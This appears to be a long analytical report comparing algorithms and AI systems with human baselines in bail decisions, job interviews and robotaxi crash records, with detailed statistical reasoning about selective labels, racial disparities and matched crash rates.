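The method assumes that both groups of judges get similar cases, and that the lenient judges are not unusually good at spotting risks that the records don't show. If they were, the people they released would have behaved better than people with similar records whom strict judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it.

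### Simulating a replacement

An algorithm that replaced judges altogether would release some people the judges jailed, and no one knows whether those people would have missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Under that assumption, the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jailed about 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

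The benefit is smaller under the much harsher assumption that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court, but the algorithm would still reduce missed dates by about 14% or jailing by about 19%. Most of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released, and what those people did after release is in the records. The algorithm also outperformed each of the 25 judges with the most cases, so its advantage was not just the result of a few bad judges lowering the average.

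The simulated policy also reduced outcomes that judges might have been trying to prevent, cutting rearrests by 11% and rearrests for violent crimes by 15%. The assumption that judges would always follow the algorithm is less realistic. Kleinberg and colleagues say that courts would surely use such a tool to advise judges, not to replace them, and that only experiments can show its real effect.

The New York judges who served as the human baseline already had help from a six-item checklist that produced a recommendation, though they seem to have given it little weight.

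Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict which defendants judges would jail, without giving it data on how anyone behaved after release. With the same 6.6-point increase in jailing, this imitation of the judges would have reduced missed court dates by 13.4%, compared with the stricter judges' 9.9%. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges react to details such as a defendant's appearance as if they were useful evidence, which may help explain why the judges did badly. If so, part of the software's advantage is consistency, and judges who applied their own standards more evenly would be a harder baseline to beat.

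The claim that the algorithm could reduce racial disparities applies only to versions deliberately constrained using defendants' race. Under the judges, 88.9% of the people in jail were from racial or ethnic minorities. The unconstrained algorithm, which had no information about race, would have raised this to 90.1%. When Kleinberg and colleagues added a rule that stopped the minority share from rising, almost all of the reduction in missed court dates remained. Other constrained versions lowered the minority share and still did better than the judges.

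### Judges and algorithms on one scale

The racial mix of a jail is a crude measure of fairness because it does not show whether similar people get similar treatment. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, compared white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, counting a missed court date or a new arrest as bad behaviour.

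To do this, they needed the misconduct rate of all defendants of each race, including those in jail. A judge who released everyone would have given them this rate, since random assignment would make that judge's defendants typical. No such judge existed, so they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, separately for each race, and extended the pattern to a release rate of 100%. Once they had estimated how much the groups differed in risk, they could remove that part of the gap in release rates.

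New York judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than the rate for Black defendants. By the most cautious estimate, the gap was still 4.2 points between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) applied the same method to an algorithm much like Kleinberg's. The algorithm had no information about race and was set to release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges released.

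| Gap in release rates, white minus Black | Judges | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 6.8 points | 10.4 points |
| Defendants with the same potential for misconduct | 4.2 points | 7.9 points |

By this measure, the algorithm's decisions would have been almost twice as unequal as those of the judges it replaced. The algorithm's figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, and other ways of extending the pattern gave 8.0 and 8.6 points.

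Few other designs measure people and software on the same scale. Both columns use New York City bail cases from the same years, the same definition of misconduct and about the same overall release rate. A correspondence study could not produce this comparison, because researchers cannot send fictitious defendants to a bail hearing. The method used here also captures unequal treatment that works through criminal records.

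The average gap combines a large racial gap among defendants who would go on to miss court or be rearrested with a much smaller one among those who would not. The published estimates imply that the algorithm would release about 65% of white defendants in the first group but only 49% of Black defendants. In the second group, it would release about 85% of white and 83% of Black defendants. Most of the inequality therefore comes from white defendants whose risk the algorithm underrates. Someone who cares mainly about keeping harmless people out of jail would consider the gap small.

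Both columns also depend on arrest records. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, Black defendants look riskier than they are, and both true gaps could be larger than the ones shown.

An algorithm can be changed to remove a racial gap in its risk scores. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that a conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This was partly because Black defendants were more likely than white defendants of equal risk to have an earlier felony conviction. Subtracting such differences from the inputs removed the gap. The new algorithm also had 12% less squared error, because it corrected for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. However, removing the gap requires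 using race explicitly, which courts might treat as illegal disparate treatment.

A court choosing between an improved algorithm and its present judges should also consider improving the judges' decisions. Arnold and colleagues estimated in the 2022 study that race-specific release quotas for the most discriminatory judges would reduce the average gap by 36%. But such quotas would raise similar legal questions.

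### COMPAS and the untrained public

The best-known dispute about risk scores began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been wrongly classed as higher risk, according to *Algorithmic fairness*. This was evidence that the tool's errors fell unequally, but the analysis had no human baseline, so it could not show whether judges without COMPAS would have been fairer.

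In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared the risk-assessment tool COMPAS with lay people rather than judges. They recruited 400 people online, showed them short descriptions of real defendants, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Several commentators have since cited the study to argue that such tools predict no better than lay people, according to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*.

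*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 645 people and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. But those conditions made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw only five facts about each defendant, all of them useful, and learned after every guess whether they had been right. Nearly half of the defendants had been rearrested, so a tendency to overestimate how common reoffending is did little to lower accuracy. Judges have to find the useful facts in long files and often never learn whether the defendant reoffended.

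The results were very different when Lin and colleagues asked participants to predict rearrest for violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants were rearrested. COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and only 60% without it, even though they were repeatedly told in the instructions how rare rearrest was.

Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also have been right 89% of the time. A better test is whether people and tools can rank defendants by risk. Lin and colleagues ran this test with data from two other states and a different tool, the LSI-R. In one state, when participants got ten additional facts and no feedback, the half of the defendants they ranked riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison. The LSI-R's figure was 74%, and random selection would be expected to give 50%. In the other state the gap was smaller,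 with 62% for the LSI-R and 57% for participants.

Lin's results are good evidence that the tie between COMPAS and the public depended on the conditions of the test. They don't show that COMPAS beats judges, because online volunteers don't decide these cases and don't represent careful professionals. Kleinberg's study is more relevant to that question because it used judges' real decisions, but it tested a different algorithm.

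### What happens when judges get the score

The algorithms that Kleinberg and Arnold tested never decided a case. Their results can support a claim that an algorithm *would be* fairer or less fair than judges if a court always followed it. In practice, judges usually receive a score or recommendation and may ignore it.

Fair recommendations can still lead to unfair decisions. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 80% of white defendants and 80% of equally risky Black defendants. If judges overrule 5% of those recommendations for white defendants and 15% for Black defendants, they release 76% of the white defendants and 68% of the Black defendants, an eight-point gap that was not in the tool's recommendations.

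Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that judges who overrule the algorithm may be adding information it lacks, or bringing back the human biases and errors it was supposed to avoid. Researchers have to study judges with and without the algorithm to tell which is happening.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment in which a judge received scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool, along with a recommendation, in randomly selected cases and decided the other cases without them. The judge made the final decision in every case, so the researchers could test the tool without using it to replace the judge. The paper calls this the first real-world field experiment of its kind.

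Random assignment also solves much of the selective labels problem, as a later paper on the method, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), and D'Amour's commentary on it explain. Suppose 1,000 cases go to each group, with these invented results:

| | Released | Missed court | Returned to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 750 | 105 | 645 |
| Judge with scores | 770 | 100 | 670 |

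The records show directly that five fewer people missed court, but not how many jailed people would have returned to court if released. Because assignment was random, both groups should include about the same number of people who would return. If 25 more of them went free in the second group, 25 fewer were jailed unnecessarily. The researchers can calculate this improvement without knowing how many people in total were jailed unnecessarily in either group.

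Repeating the calculation for each racial group would show whether the tool makes the judge's errors more or less equal across groups. It may not settle whether the algorithm alone would be fairer than the judge, because if the algorithm would release people in both groups whom the judge jailed, no one knows how those people would have behaved if released. The experiment can then give only a range for that comparison.

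Judges also responded to recommendations in a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, which Kleinberg and colleagues summarise. Eight of the 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on predicted risk. Their decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other eight judges' decisions did.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to judges taking less of the blame if a defendant reoffends after they followed a recommendation. If that is right, two tools that predict equally well could have quite different effects, depending on what they recommend at each level of risk.

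In a brief review, Arnold and colleagues report that studies of people working with algorithms have found mixed effects on both accuracy and racial disparities. The studies include work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on judges' use of risk scores. A simulated gain is therefore weak evidence of what a court will achieve after it adopts a tool.

### Randomising the interviewer

Employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so a comparison that uses only people who were hired has the same fault as one that uses only released defendants.

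The experiment with 70,000 applicants described earlier avoids much of this problem. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that was filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). The main results compare applications assigned directly to a human interviewer with those assigned directly to the AI, 53,660 in total (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026).

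AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17% compared with human interviews, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The figures cover all applicants in each group, including those who got no offer. Since job starts and the number still employed after 30 days rose by almost the same proportion, people who started after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for a month as those who started after a human one.

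In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report that the hired workers were no less productive. They attribute the gain partly to consistency, since the AI's interviews varied less but still adapted to each applicant. This resembles Kleinberg's finding that a model trained to imitate the judges outperformed them.

However, about 7% of the AI interviews had technical faults, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interview notes, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

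The human baseline is unusually good here, because the interviewers were the people whose work the AI would take over. However, the 12% gain may overstate the effect of using AI for everyone at the firm. If the number of jobs was fixed, an additional offer to someone the AI interviewed might have meant one fewer for someone a human interviewed. The measured gain would then include offers that only moved from one group to the other. This matters less if the employers had plenty of vacancies.

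A higher offer rate doesn't show that the AI was fairer, since one group could have received all the additional offers. Human recruiters also made every hiring decision. To support a claim that AI is fairer than the recruiters it replaces, an employer would have to randomly assign applicants to an entirely AI or entirely human process, then compare the gaps between groups in offers and later outcomes.

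A modest improvement in fairness would be hard to measure, even in a very large trial. Suppose recruiters assess half of 53,660 applicants and an AI assesses the other half. Each half is split equally between two demographic groups, and about 10% of applicants get an offer. If we measure the gap in offer rates between the groups, the difference between the recruiters' gap and the AI's gap would have a margin of error of about one percentage point. If the recruiters had a gap of two points, the trial could probably show that the AI had eliminated it, but might not show that the AI had halved it.

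## Crash records: robotaxis compared with ordinary drivers

Court and loan records lack the outcomes of people whom a judge jailed or a lender refused. In crash records, the problem is uneven reporting. Under a federal order, robotaxi companies report a far larger share of their crashes than human drivers do, so the two groups' reported crashes per mile aren't comparable.

Whether Waymo's driverless cars crash more often than human drivers depends on which incidents are counted. Between 2021 and 2024, the cars covered about 50 million miles and had 372 reported incidents on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. That is 83% higher than the rate for human drivers in the same four urban areas, who had 4.06 crashes per million miles in police records. But most of the 372 incidents were too minor for an ordinary driver to report. When Teoh and colleagues counted only the crashes that such a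 driver would probably have reported, the total fell to 64, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate.

### How 1,692 reports became 64 crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where Teoh and colleagues did this work, is the most useful outside check on Waymo's own figures. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They collected the 1,692 reports that companies had filed under the federal order between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies file updates, and two companies sometimes report the same crash, so these reduced to 977 incidents.
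2. They removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes (a parking-gate arm coming down on a car, for example). Two more had no usable description, which left 736.
3. They read the company's description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. Two of the three researchers had to agree. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.
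4. Of those 159, they kept the 64 that involved a Waymo car with no human driver, because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate.
5. They compared that rate with police-reported crashes in the same areas and years, leaving out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them.

The ratio of the two rates is 0.32. Its margin of error depends almost entirely on the smaller count:

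standard error of the ratio's logarithm = √(1/64 + 1/900,000) ≈ 0.125

which gives a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. The 900,000 human crashes add almost nothing to the uncertainty. Waymo could be compared with every driver in the country and the interval would hardly shrink.

The third step is a matter of judgement, so the researchers could have misclassified some incidents. If only the definite cases counted, Waymo would have 25 crashes and a rate 88% below the human one. To reach the human rate, Waymo would need 203 crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss 139 of the 308 incidents they left out.

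Teoh and colleagues may have dismissed some incidents they should have counted. The federal reports mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" incidents, 42% of the "maybe" ones and 16% of those judged too minor. Because the dismissed group is so much larger than the other two, these percentages imply police involvement in about 180 incidents across all companies, compared with the 159 that Teoh and colleagues counted. This suggests that they counted too few crashes, although they take the percentages as a sign that they counted too many. Applied to Waymo's driverless cars, the same percentages give about 83 crashes, a rate 59% below the human one. The true reduction is probably larger, since police can attend an incident without filing a crash report.

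The injury figures are more favourable to Waymo. Its cars had 14 injury crashes, or 0.28 per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers. Another seven Waymo crashes were of unknown severity. If all seven injured someone, and none of the human crashes of unknown severity did, Waymo's rate would still be 72% lower.

The 31 crashes with an empty Waymo partly explain the low injury rate. Of the 33 crashes with people aboard, 45% caused an injury or had an unknown severity, compared with 19% of those with an empty car. If the empty cars had matched the 45%, Waymo's advantage in this category would fall from 75% to about 66%, so empty cars account for a modest part of the gap. Waymo cites airbags as further evidence, because its cars' airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

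### Results by city

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Rates are crashes per million miles. The Austin result is based on two crashes, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times the human rate. With one fewer crash, Austin would have shown a 48% reduction. The result is not evidence that Waymo drives badly there. But by June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

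The Phoenix comparison may slightly favor Waymo. Arizona's threshold for a police report was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so its records should include more minor human crashes. The estimate of human mileage in Phoenix also fell by almost a fifth in 2024 while crashes stayed level, which raised the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues suspect the drop in mileage reflects a data error or a change in reporting, but they found that it did not change their overall conclusion.

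The pooled human rate of 4.06 is also flawed because it weights each city by human mileage rather than Waymo's. Los Angeles makes up 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Reweighting the human rates to match Waymo's mileage gives about 192 expected crashes, which lowers the reduction only from 68% to 67%.

### What a fair comparison has to match

Much of the method comes from the *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), where RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The checklist has 15 recommendations for judging automated cars by their record on the road. Five concern the quality of the comparison, five what researchers should disclose, and five how to interpret the results. Its authors came from Waymo, its then-rival Cruise, insurers and universities, and two of them later carried out the Insurance Institute's study. They are not neutral, but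 they recommend choosing assumptions that understate the safety of automated cars whenever the right one is unclear.

| Mismatch | Effect on a raw comparison | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting thresholds | Robotaxis have hundreds of incidents that no driver would report | Drop the minor ones, or count only crashes that set off an airbag |
| Unreported human crashes | People look safer than they are | Raise the human rate, and show the result without the increase too |
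| Crashes and crashed vehicles | The human rate comes out about 44% too low | Count every vehicle in each human crash |
| Roads and places | Depends on where the robotaxis drive | Use the same road types and weight areas by robotaxi mileage |
| Hours | Depends on when they drive | Match the hours if human mileage by hour exists |
| Vehicle types | Human records include trucks and buses | Use passenger vehicles only |

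The thresholds for reporting a crash differ greatly. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mph, which usually means scratches and dents. Counting only crashes that required a tow doesn't make the comparison fair, because a small knock can disable a robotaxi's sensors, and the company then has to tow a car that a person could have driven home. Since June 2025, the federal reporting order has used damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. This will make future comparisons easier, but a fall in the number of reports after that date could come from the new rule rather than better driving.

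Human drivers have reasons to keep quiet about crashes that do meet the threshold. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's announcement of its study, mentions the fear of higher insurance premiums. If a share *u* of crashes goes unreported, the correction is

true rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − *u*)

For injury crashes, *u*, the share that goes unreported, is about 32%, so adjusting for it raises the human rate by 47%. Without this adjustment, Waymo's current 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo's website gives *u* as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The first would multiply the human rate by 2.5 and the second by 3.3. Comparisons of minor crashes therefore depend largely on a guess, and injuries and airbag deployments are better outcomes to compare.

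Driving hours are the hardest item in the table to match, because public data on human mileage are annual averages. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If the difference arises because robotaxis do more of their driving at night, when people crash more often, then the all-day human rate is lower than the rate for people driving the same hours, and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

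### The dispute over crashes and crashed vehicles

National statistics often count crashes, while a robotaxi company counts how many of its own cars were in crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and collides with someone else's car has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it looks twice as bad when compared with one crash in 200 miles.

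In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Only the rate of crashed vehicles is comparable with a robotaxi fleet's rate.

In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues accuse several outside critics and academics of using the first. They name a 2024 paper by Missy Cummings, a safety engineer at George Mason University, among the studies with this error. They also object to using national totals to judge a service that runs in a few cities. All five authors work for Waymo, but their objection about units is arithmetically correct.

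Errors in units and thresholds compound each other. Someone who counted all 372 Waymo incidents and divided the human rate by 1.8 would compare 7.4 with about 2.3 and conclude that Waymo crashes more than three times as often as people. The matched figures show it crashing about a third as often, so the two mistakes together change the answer roughly tenfold.

Cummings also makes a broader argument that does not depend on units. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* quotes her view that the technology might just replace drivers' errors with "human coding errors". Any crashes that coding errors have caused so far are already in the totals, which are low. But a software update could introduce a fault into thousands of cars at once, whereas a person's bad habit affects only the car they are driving. The totals are weaker evidence against that risk, because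 most of the recorded miles were driven by older software.

### Why San Francisco gives two answers

Teoh and colleagues found a 35% reduction in all comparable crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The outcomes and years differ, but most of the disagreement comes from the human baseline. Waymo compares its cars with passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It then weights small areas by how many miles its cars drive in each, using a method by Chen and colleagues, who are also at Waymo.

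The weighting matters because where robotaxis drive depends on where their customers are. Chen's team found that Waymo's early test area in San Francisco had a lower human crash rate than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars moved into denser neighbourhoods, and the human crash rate for the areas they served rose to more than 30% above that average. Against a fixed benchmark, the software would have appeared to get worse simply because the cars had moved to streets where people crash more often.

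Injury rates show how far the two baselines differ. The third column below raises the institute's human rates by 47% to account for unreported crashes, as Waymo does with its own human rates.

| Injury crashes per million miles | People, Teoh and colleagues | The same, adjusted | People, Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
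| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for the whole difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate for human drivers is still 3.6 times as high as the institute's. Chen's weighting can explain only part of that gap. Geography presumably explains most of the rest, because Teoh and colleagues used the entire urban area, including places such as Oakland where Waymo did not operate, while Waymo's benchmark reflects the busiest parts of the city, where its cars drive. Many California crash records also lacked coordinates, so the institute matched them by place name and may have missed some.

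Waymo's baseline is the better one for San Francisco, because robotaxis downtown replace human driving downtown. But its headline figure depends heavily on that city. San Francisco and its surroundings account for 30% of Waymo's miles and 59% of the 841 injury crashes that it says its cars avoided. If the human rate there were 1.87 instead of 6.71, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 71%. Also removing the adjustment for unreported crashes would lower it to 57%. Even under these deliberately harsh assumptions, Waymo's cars have less than half the injury crash rate of human drivers.

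### From 7 million miles to 271 million

Waymo's researchers have repeated their comparison as its fleet has grown. The early results below come from the summaries in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance. The figure for more than 220 million miles comes from Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

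| Driverless miles | Reduction compared with average human drivers |
|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 80% for injury crashes, 55% for police-reported crashes |
| 25.3 million | 92% for injury claims, 88% for property-damage claims |
| 71.1 million | 71% for crashes with an airbag deployment |
| 170.7 million (December 2025) | 92% for crashes with serious injury or death |
| More than 220 million | 94% for crashes with serious injury or death |
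| 271.3 million (June 2026) | 82% for injury crashes, 82% for airbag crashes, 95% for serious injury or death |

The reduction in injury crashes has stayed close to 80% while Waymo's mileage grew almost fortyfold and its service spread to new cities, which is good evidence that the early result was not luck. But the rows are less independent than they look, because each total includes the earlier miles and Waymo staff took part in all of the studies. The insurance study, which Waymo carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, adds the most new evidence because a claim does not require a police report. Waymo also publishes its crash list and its mileage by small area, so anyone can redo the weighting.

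Axios also reports Waymo's claim that it is "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". This is fair for crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers have about 19 times Waymo's rate. It exaggerates the difference for injury crashes, where the human rate is 5.6 times Waymo's, and for crashes worth reporting, where it is 3 times Waymo's in the institute's study.

Running totals are a poor measure of the current software's safety. For the period to December 2025, Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes, or 35 fewer than its benchmark, which implies that about three occurred. The figures to June 2026, 95% and 55 fewer, also imply about three. So Waymo seems to have added no serious crashes in the first half of 2026, when it drove about 100 million miles and its benchmark would predict about 20. This looks like an improvement, but recent crashes are also the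 most likely to be missing from the count, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains a police report confirming a serious injury.

### The crashes that remain

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is much larger for some types of crash than for others. By June 2026, its cars had been in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the human benchmark. They had been in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

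The institute's data don't support the idea that robotaxis brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them, but they don't rule it out. Another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo in 13 of the comparable two-vehicle crashes, a rate 40% below the human one, with an interval from 65% lower to 3% higher. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead only twice, 91% below the human rate. A robotaxi can avoid that kind of crash by leaving enough room, but it can do much less about the driver behind.

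These totals include every crash regardless of fault, so a rough benchmark is a driver who never causes a crash but also never avoids anyone else's mistake. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If one driver causes each crash, the benchmark driver would have about 56% fewer crashes than average. The institute's 68% reduction is somewhat larger, and the reductions in injury crashes are much larger. Waymo's cars therefore probably avoid some crashes that other people would otherwise have caused, as well as causing few themselves. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo to be the main or possible main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

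### Tesla's supervised driving

Tesla makes a superficially similar claim for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches and takes over when necessary. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a review of the technology, Tesla reports about 1.5 million miles per minor collision with the system engaged and about 0.23 million for its benchmark of general driving. Converted to rates, as the RAVE checklist recommends, these figures give 0.67 minor collisions per million miles with the system engaged, 85% fewer than the benchmark's 4.3.

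This is close to Waymo's figure for injuries, but Waymo's rate is for cars with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's is for a system supervised by an attentive human. Mistakes that the human corrects in time don't count, so Tesla's rate could be excellent even if the software alone would crash every week. At most, the figure is evidence that supervised driving is safe, not that the supervisor is unnecessary.

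The benchmark is also weak because, as the review points out, many average drivers are in older cars without modern safety equipment. The review suggests comparing the system with Teslas that people drive manually with their safety features on. That way, the difference between an old car and a new Tesla would not count as a benefit of the software.

Another problem is that drivers choose when to switch the system on. Suppose people have 1 collision per million miles on freeways and 5 on city streets, and drive equally on both, so that their average is 3. A system that is exactly as safe as people on each type of road, but that drivers use on freeways 90% of the time, would have

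(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 5) = 1.4 collisions per million miles

and would seem to prevent more than half of all collisions. Drivers who switch it off in heavy rain or at confusing junctions would make it look better still. A fair test would compare the same model of car on the same roads with and without the system, and would also report how often drivers had to intervene.

### Companies without a mileage figure

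Federal rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Scanlon and Kusano's team knew of only one company, their own, that had given researchers both crash and mileage data in usable detail. Teoh and colleagues found 50 comparable crashes for Cruise, ten for Amazon's Zoox and ten for everyone else, but could not calculate crash rates from any of these counts.

Cruise had 41 crashes without a driver on board. At the institute's pooled human rate, people would have that many in about 10 million miles, or in 17 million at the lower rate for the San Francisco area, where most of Cruise's crashes happened. Cruise was safer than people if it drove further than that and more dangerous if it drove less, but the crash reports don't show which.

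The types of crash offer only hints about how the companies compare. Side-impact collisions made up 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's, but a company can have a large share of one type because it has few of the others. Waymo's record is therefore not evidence that robotaxis in general are safer than people. A regulator could cheaply fill this gap in the data by requiring every company to report its mileage each month, by place and by whether a human was driving, as Teoh and colleagues recommend.

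### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Americans had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet would need

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.000000012) ≈ 250 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Waymo passed that distance in the first half of 2026.

But this calculation has the same unit mismatch as the dispute over crashes. The 1.2 is a count of deaths, while a robotaxi company would count its own cars in fatal crashes, and many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle. The institute's data allow a better match. Human drivers in the four urban areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles away from freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet with no fatal crashes would need only about 136 million miles to show that it is safer by this measure.

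Each fatal crash raises the requirement, whoever caused it:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.2 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 395 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 525 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 646 million | 352 million |

The federal reports contain no fatal crash involving any company's automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024. This is very weak evidence that Waymo's driverless cars are safer than average drivers, who would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have had no fatal crashes over that distance about a third of the time.

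Waymo's later figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death by June 2026, not counting any still waiting for a police report. 271 million miles would be enough to show that Waymo's fatal-crash rate is below the matched human rate if at most one crash was fatal, but not if two or three were.

Waymo's low rate of injury crashes doesn't establish that its cars also reduce deaths, because minor and fatal crashes often have different causes. The RAVE checklist warns against extrapolating from one to the other. A fleet could eliminate most low-speed collisions at intersections and still handle a rare high-speed emergency badly. The combined figure for serious injuries and deaths is very encouraging, but three crashes are too few to show whether deaths alone have fallen as much.

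Waymo will soon have driven enough miles. At its early 2026 pace of about 100 million miles every six months, it would reach 352 million around the end of the year. To support the stronger claim that its fatal-crash rate is at most half the human rate, Waymo would need twice the miles in the table.

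## The careful driver as a baseline: models, law and public demand

The crash records compare Waymo with average drivers. That average includes people who were drunk or texting and, as Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* notes, seventeen-year-olds with learner's permits. Critics object that a machine deserves little credit for beating an average that includes them. Goodall's *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes a car that crashes at the average rate as "somewhere between drunk and sober".

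The argument for including drunk drivers in the baseline is that they are on the road, and a robotaxi that takes one home replaces that drunk driving. Waymo uses all local drivers as its baseline for much the same reason.

Which side is right depends on whose driving the system replaces. Suppose impaired people drive 5% of the miles in a city and have 10 crashes per million miles, while everyone else has 1. The average is then (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 10) = 1.45. An automated car with 1.2 crashes per million miles crashes 17% less often than that average.

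If the car replaces a typical mix of driving, crashes on the miles it replaces fall by 17%. If only sober people use it, crashes rise by 20%. If half the miles it replaces would have been driven drunk, the human rate is 5.5, and crashes fall by 78%. The average is therefore a fair baseline for a service that replaces average driving, but a poor one for a sober person deciding whether to let the car drive.

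### Goodall's model driver

One way to build a careful-human baseline is to take real crash rates and remove the effect of bad driving. Goodall did this with a study that filmed more than 3,500 American drivers over about 30 million miles. Analysts had examined 905 crashes and 19,732 short clips of ordinary driving and noted whether the driver was impaired, tired, distracted or reckless. Goodall calls driving with none of these faults "model driving".

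Model driving accounted for 12.3% of the crashes. To turn that into a crash rate, Goodall needed its share of all driving, which he worked out from the figures for distraction. Distracted drivers had 68.3% of the crashes and appeared in 51.93% of the clips, and their crash rate was twice that of model drivers (an *odds ratio* of 2). If *b* is the share of clips that showed model driving,

2 = (0.683 ÷ 0.5193) ÷ (0.123 ÷ *b*), so *b* = 0.187

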